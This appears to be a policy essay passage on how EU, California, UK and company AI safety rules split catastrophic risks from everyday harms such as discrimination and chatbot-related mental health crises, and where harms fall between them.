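Analyzing everyday and catastrophic harms separately protects the catastrophe team's time, because a manager can't move its biologist to drug errors whenever complaints rise. But some harms fit neither team's definition. If a shared database gives wrong answers, the everyday team may treat each one as a single patient's problem, while the catastrophe team, which is looking for attackers, may never hear about the database.

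A shared search should catch the database and still protect the catastrophe team's time. However, someone has to sort the hazards, and a badly sorted one may get lost. The company also still has to choose between drug errors and pathogens, but it does so when it sets the two teams' budgets. An annual choice is probably less influenced by the latest complaints. The case for a shared search rests on this kind of reasoning and on the record of other industries, since nobody seems to have compared the three arrangements directly.

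### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk *systems* and for the most capable general-purpose *models*. High-risk systems have sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that these duties apply to a model if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

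A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

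This definition doesn't separate frequent harms from catastrophes. It has no minimum number of deaths, and it includes fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination could count. But the risk must be "specific" to advanced models, so a developer might leave discrimination out if an older, weaker model could discriminate in the same way.

The digital rights group CDT describes in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) how a harm could then fall outside both sets of duties. Suppose a housing office buys a system that screens benefit claims, and the system runs on a general-purpose model that misreads claims written in a minority's dialect. Article 9 covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. CDT argues that redesigning the system is unlikely to change the underlying model, so the fault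 would be outside the provider's duties. The model's developer might not have to look for it either.

CDT slightly overstates the gap, since the provider could choose another model or have staff check rejected claims. But the provider first has to know about the fault, and the draft CDT criticised did not require developers to tell their business customers how they had checked the training data for bias.

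### How the EU's list went from six risks to four

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. The independent experts who led the drafting had to decide which systemic risks every signatory would have to assess, and they changed the list several times. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six risks in the first version, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes the reduction to four.

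| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory, but excluding deliberate misuse |
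| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

Critics objected from the start that the list favoured remote dangers. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, made this complaint about the first draft in its *EU AI Act* (2024). It expected most systemic harm to come from careless commercial use on a huge scale. For example, faulty AI-written code might cause a worldwide outage, or a model might misjudge people's claims for unemployment benefits. Hugging Face applied the distraction argument to the draft, warning that work on these likelier harms would go short of resources.

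Hugging Face also suspected that the list resembled the largest developers' own safety frameworks because the drafters needed measures those companies would accept. That is plausible, but Hugging Face has an interest too, since many of its users are small developers who would struggle to pay for tests of weapons risks.

The third draft made it optional to assess discrimination risks, on the grounds that they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in a letter to the European Commission that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). In a separate letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners also protested that the draft had downgraded the risks of child abuse images and of intimate images shared without consent.

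CDT found gaps in each of the other laws. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also disputed that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, discrimination could meet even a narrow reading of "specific".

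Industry wanted an even shorter list of mandatory risks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to move manipulation to the optional list. It argued that whether a model manipulates people depends mostly on the product around it, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) proposed moving manipulation, weapons and loss of control to the optional list, at least until a review two years later, arguing that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for them.

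The industry submission repeatedly mentions "finite" risk management resources, which is close to the dilution argument. But it applied this point to much more than everyday harms, and its requests to the drafters included dropping compulsory outside assessments and the reporting of near misses. Near misses were the most useful warnings at Texas City, so no longer reporting them to save time could easily make a catastrophe more likely. A company that says it needs to concentrate on the worst risks should be able to show that the hours it saves go to them.

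### What the final Code requires

The final Code is closer to a shared search than any of the drafts were. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, developers begin by listing risks that their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to draw on a list of examples that covers major accidents, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and public mental health, among others, and take account of past incidents and near misses.

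Next, they decide which of these risks are systemic, using the conditions in the Act. They must also include the four compulsory risks. For every risk on the list, they write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for what is acceptable. These steps amount to a hazard analysis, though the Code lets each developer choose its methods.

The criteria are stricter for the compulsory risks. Developers must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Such a limit can apply even if an attack seems unlikely. For other systemic risks, developers may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit the risk. They can release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

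The Code also requires company boards to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get enough money, staff, information and computing power. One way to comply is to assign the monitoring of these risks to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This seems a sensible precaution, because the process safety manager at Texas City had good information but little power. However, the Code doesn't set a minimum number of analysts or reserve any of their time for a particular risk.

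In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS welcomed the Code's final text as an important answer to civil society's demands. The compulsory list of harms had not grown, but every signatory now had to consider the other harms in its search for risks.

The Code's weak point is that it has no step for handing over a harm once a company decides the harm isn't systemic. Under a full shared search, the harm would go to an everyday team with its own limits. Under the Code, a company can consider discrimination, decide that it isn't systemic because older models discriminate too, and stop there. Another law may require someone to deal with the discrimination, but the Code doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

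The Code's chairs would probably defend this as necessary to keep the scope manageable. They assumed when they wrote the Code that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they want the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares a general-purpose model to a car engine that regulators check once, without certifying every car that uses it. The comparison supports checking models as well as products, and it also supports looking for discrimination at the model stage, because a fault in the engine affects every car that uses it.

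### California's threshold

California requires a separate analysis for catastrophes under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

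These companies must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, though the developers' public documents don't name anyone responsible for this.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and in which the model did something on a specified list. (An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly.) AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* mentions expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or murder that a model carries out autonomously.

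Like the Seveso directives for chemical plants, SB 53 makes companies prepare for disasters even if they have an excellent record on small accidents and no customer has complained. But the law doesn't cover harms spread over many separate conversations, or a rigged election that kills nobody and damages no property. Companies are free to look for these harms, but the law gives them no reason to.

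Other state laws are supposed to deal with some of these harms. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, describes state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Separate laws have the same weakness as separate teams inside a company, because each legislature chooses the harms it has heard about, and a new harm may not be covered by any law. But a legislature can pass a narrow law quickly, and lawmakers might have taken years to agree on one bill that covered everything.

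### Britain's institute and the companies' own frameworks

In February 2025, the British government narrowed the scope of its AI Safety Institute, a research body, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child abuse.

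The new scope therefore still includes some very frequent harms, such as fraud, which hurts many people a little at a time, much like bad medical advice. Fraud is included because a criminal is responsible for it, whereas a benefits system that wrongly rejects thousands of families falls outside the institute's focus. This exclusion matters less than it would for a regulator, because the institute has no rules to enforce, but the institute does influence which tests exist. If a government's best-staffed technical team doesn't develop tests for bias, developers have fewer to use.

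The leading developers also mostly separate catastrophes from everyday harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the company's other policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise concerns catastrophic risks, while a separate usage policy forbids uses such as promoting self-harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, though only for severe, large-scale harm.

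These companies do address frequent harms, but mainly in documents other than their catastrophe frameworks. This can work well if those policies carry similar weight to the frameworks. The frameworks set out what the company will do before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. Usage policies mainly list what customers may not do, but a family can get wrong advice about housing benefit without breaking any rule.

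The frameworks are also narrower than a hazard analysis. They mostly name a few dangerous capabilities in advance and set a threshold for each, which is useful once someone has found the right hazards. A company can't learn from these thresholds that hundreds of hospitals depend on one drug database. The EU's Code requires a broader search, and a company that follows it properly would have a better chance of discovering that dependence.

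### One borderline harm

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company has 100 million users, and each year long conversations with the chatbot seriously worsen a mental health crisis for one in 10,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those 10,000 people dies, that is 100 deaths a year. Each user's annual risk of death is only one in a million, no single conversation hurts more than one person, and the model is doing roughly what its developers trained it to do. The harm is frequent, but it kills as many people each year as a plane crash.

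Suppose a company's only safety team ranks all hazards in a single list. The list includes a psychological harm expected to kill 100 people a year and an engineered pathogen with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a million people, which also comes to 100 expected deaths a year. The psychological harm has case files and grieving families, while the pathogen's risk is an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The team will probably put the psychological harm first. That would be reasonable for this year's budget, but it could be a terrible decision if the company repeats it every year and never analyses the pathogen.

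If a company analyses catastrophes and everyday harms separately, the catastrophe team can correctly say that the harm is not its job. Someone else will analyse it only if the company has a team for everyday harms and that team looks for problems in a way that can find it. A team that reviews conversations one reply at a time would probably miss it.

With a shared search, both teams would learn of the hazard at the start. The everyday team would be responsible for it and might set a limit of one serious case per 100,000 users a year, when the company's current rate is ten times that. The catastrophe team would not have to work on it, but might notice a cause that could also contribute to catastrophes, such as training that rewards agreement.

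The laws and company policies lead to different answers about who has to do this work:

| Rule | Does someone have to analyse the harm in advance? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Usually not, because general conversation is not a high-risk use |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must consider public mental health, but must analyse this harm fully only if it decides the risk is systemic |
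| California's SB 53 | No, because the deaths come from separate conversations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No, because 100 deaths a year is below its scale |

The answer under the Code depends on how the company argues. It could say that people became too attached to much weaker chatbots years ago, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models. Or it could say that better memory and more persuasive conversation worsen the harm with each new model, which would make it systemic. The evidence might support either, and the company has a financial reason to prefer the first. If it chose the second, it would have to write scenarios, estimate the harm, set criteria for what is acceptable and hold back a model that failed them.

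Even if the company leaves the harm off its list, the Code requires it to report serious incidents. It has 10 days to report a death once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health. It must also investigate the causes and use what it learns when it next searches for risks. Enough reports could lead the company to add the harm to its list, but only after people had died and someone had connected their deaths with the chatbot.

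Other rules cover parts of the problem. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law should help some of the 10,000, but probably not a user who becomes increasingly deluded without mentioning suicide. The same month, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the routine tests it runs before releasing a model. No catastrophe framework had required these tests, and the company could drop them without breaking SB 53.
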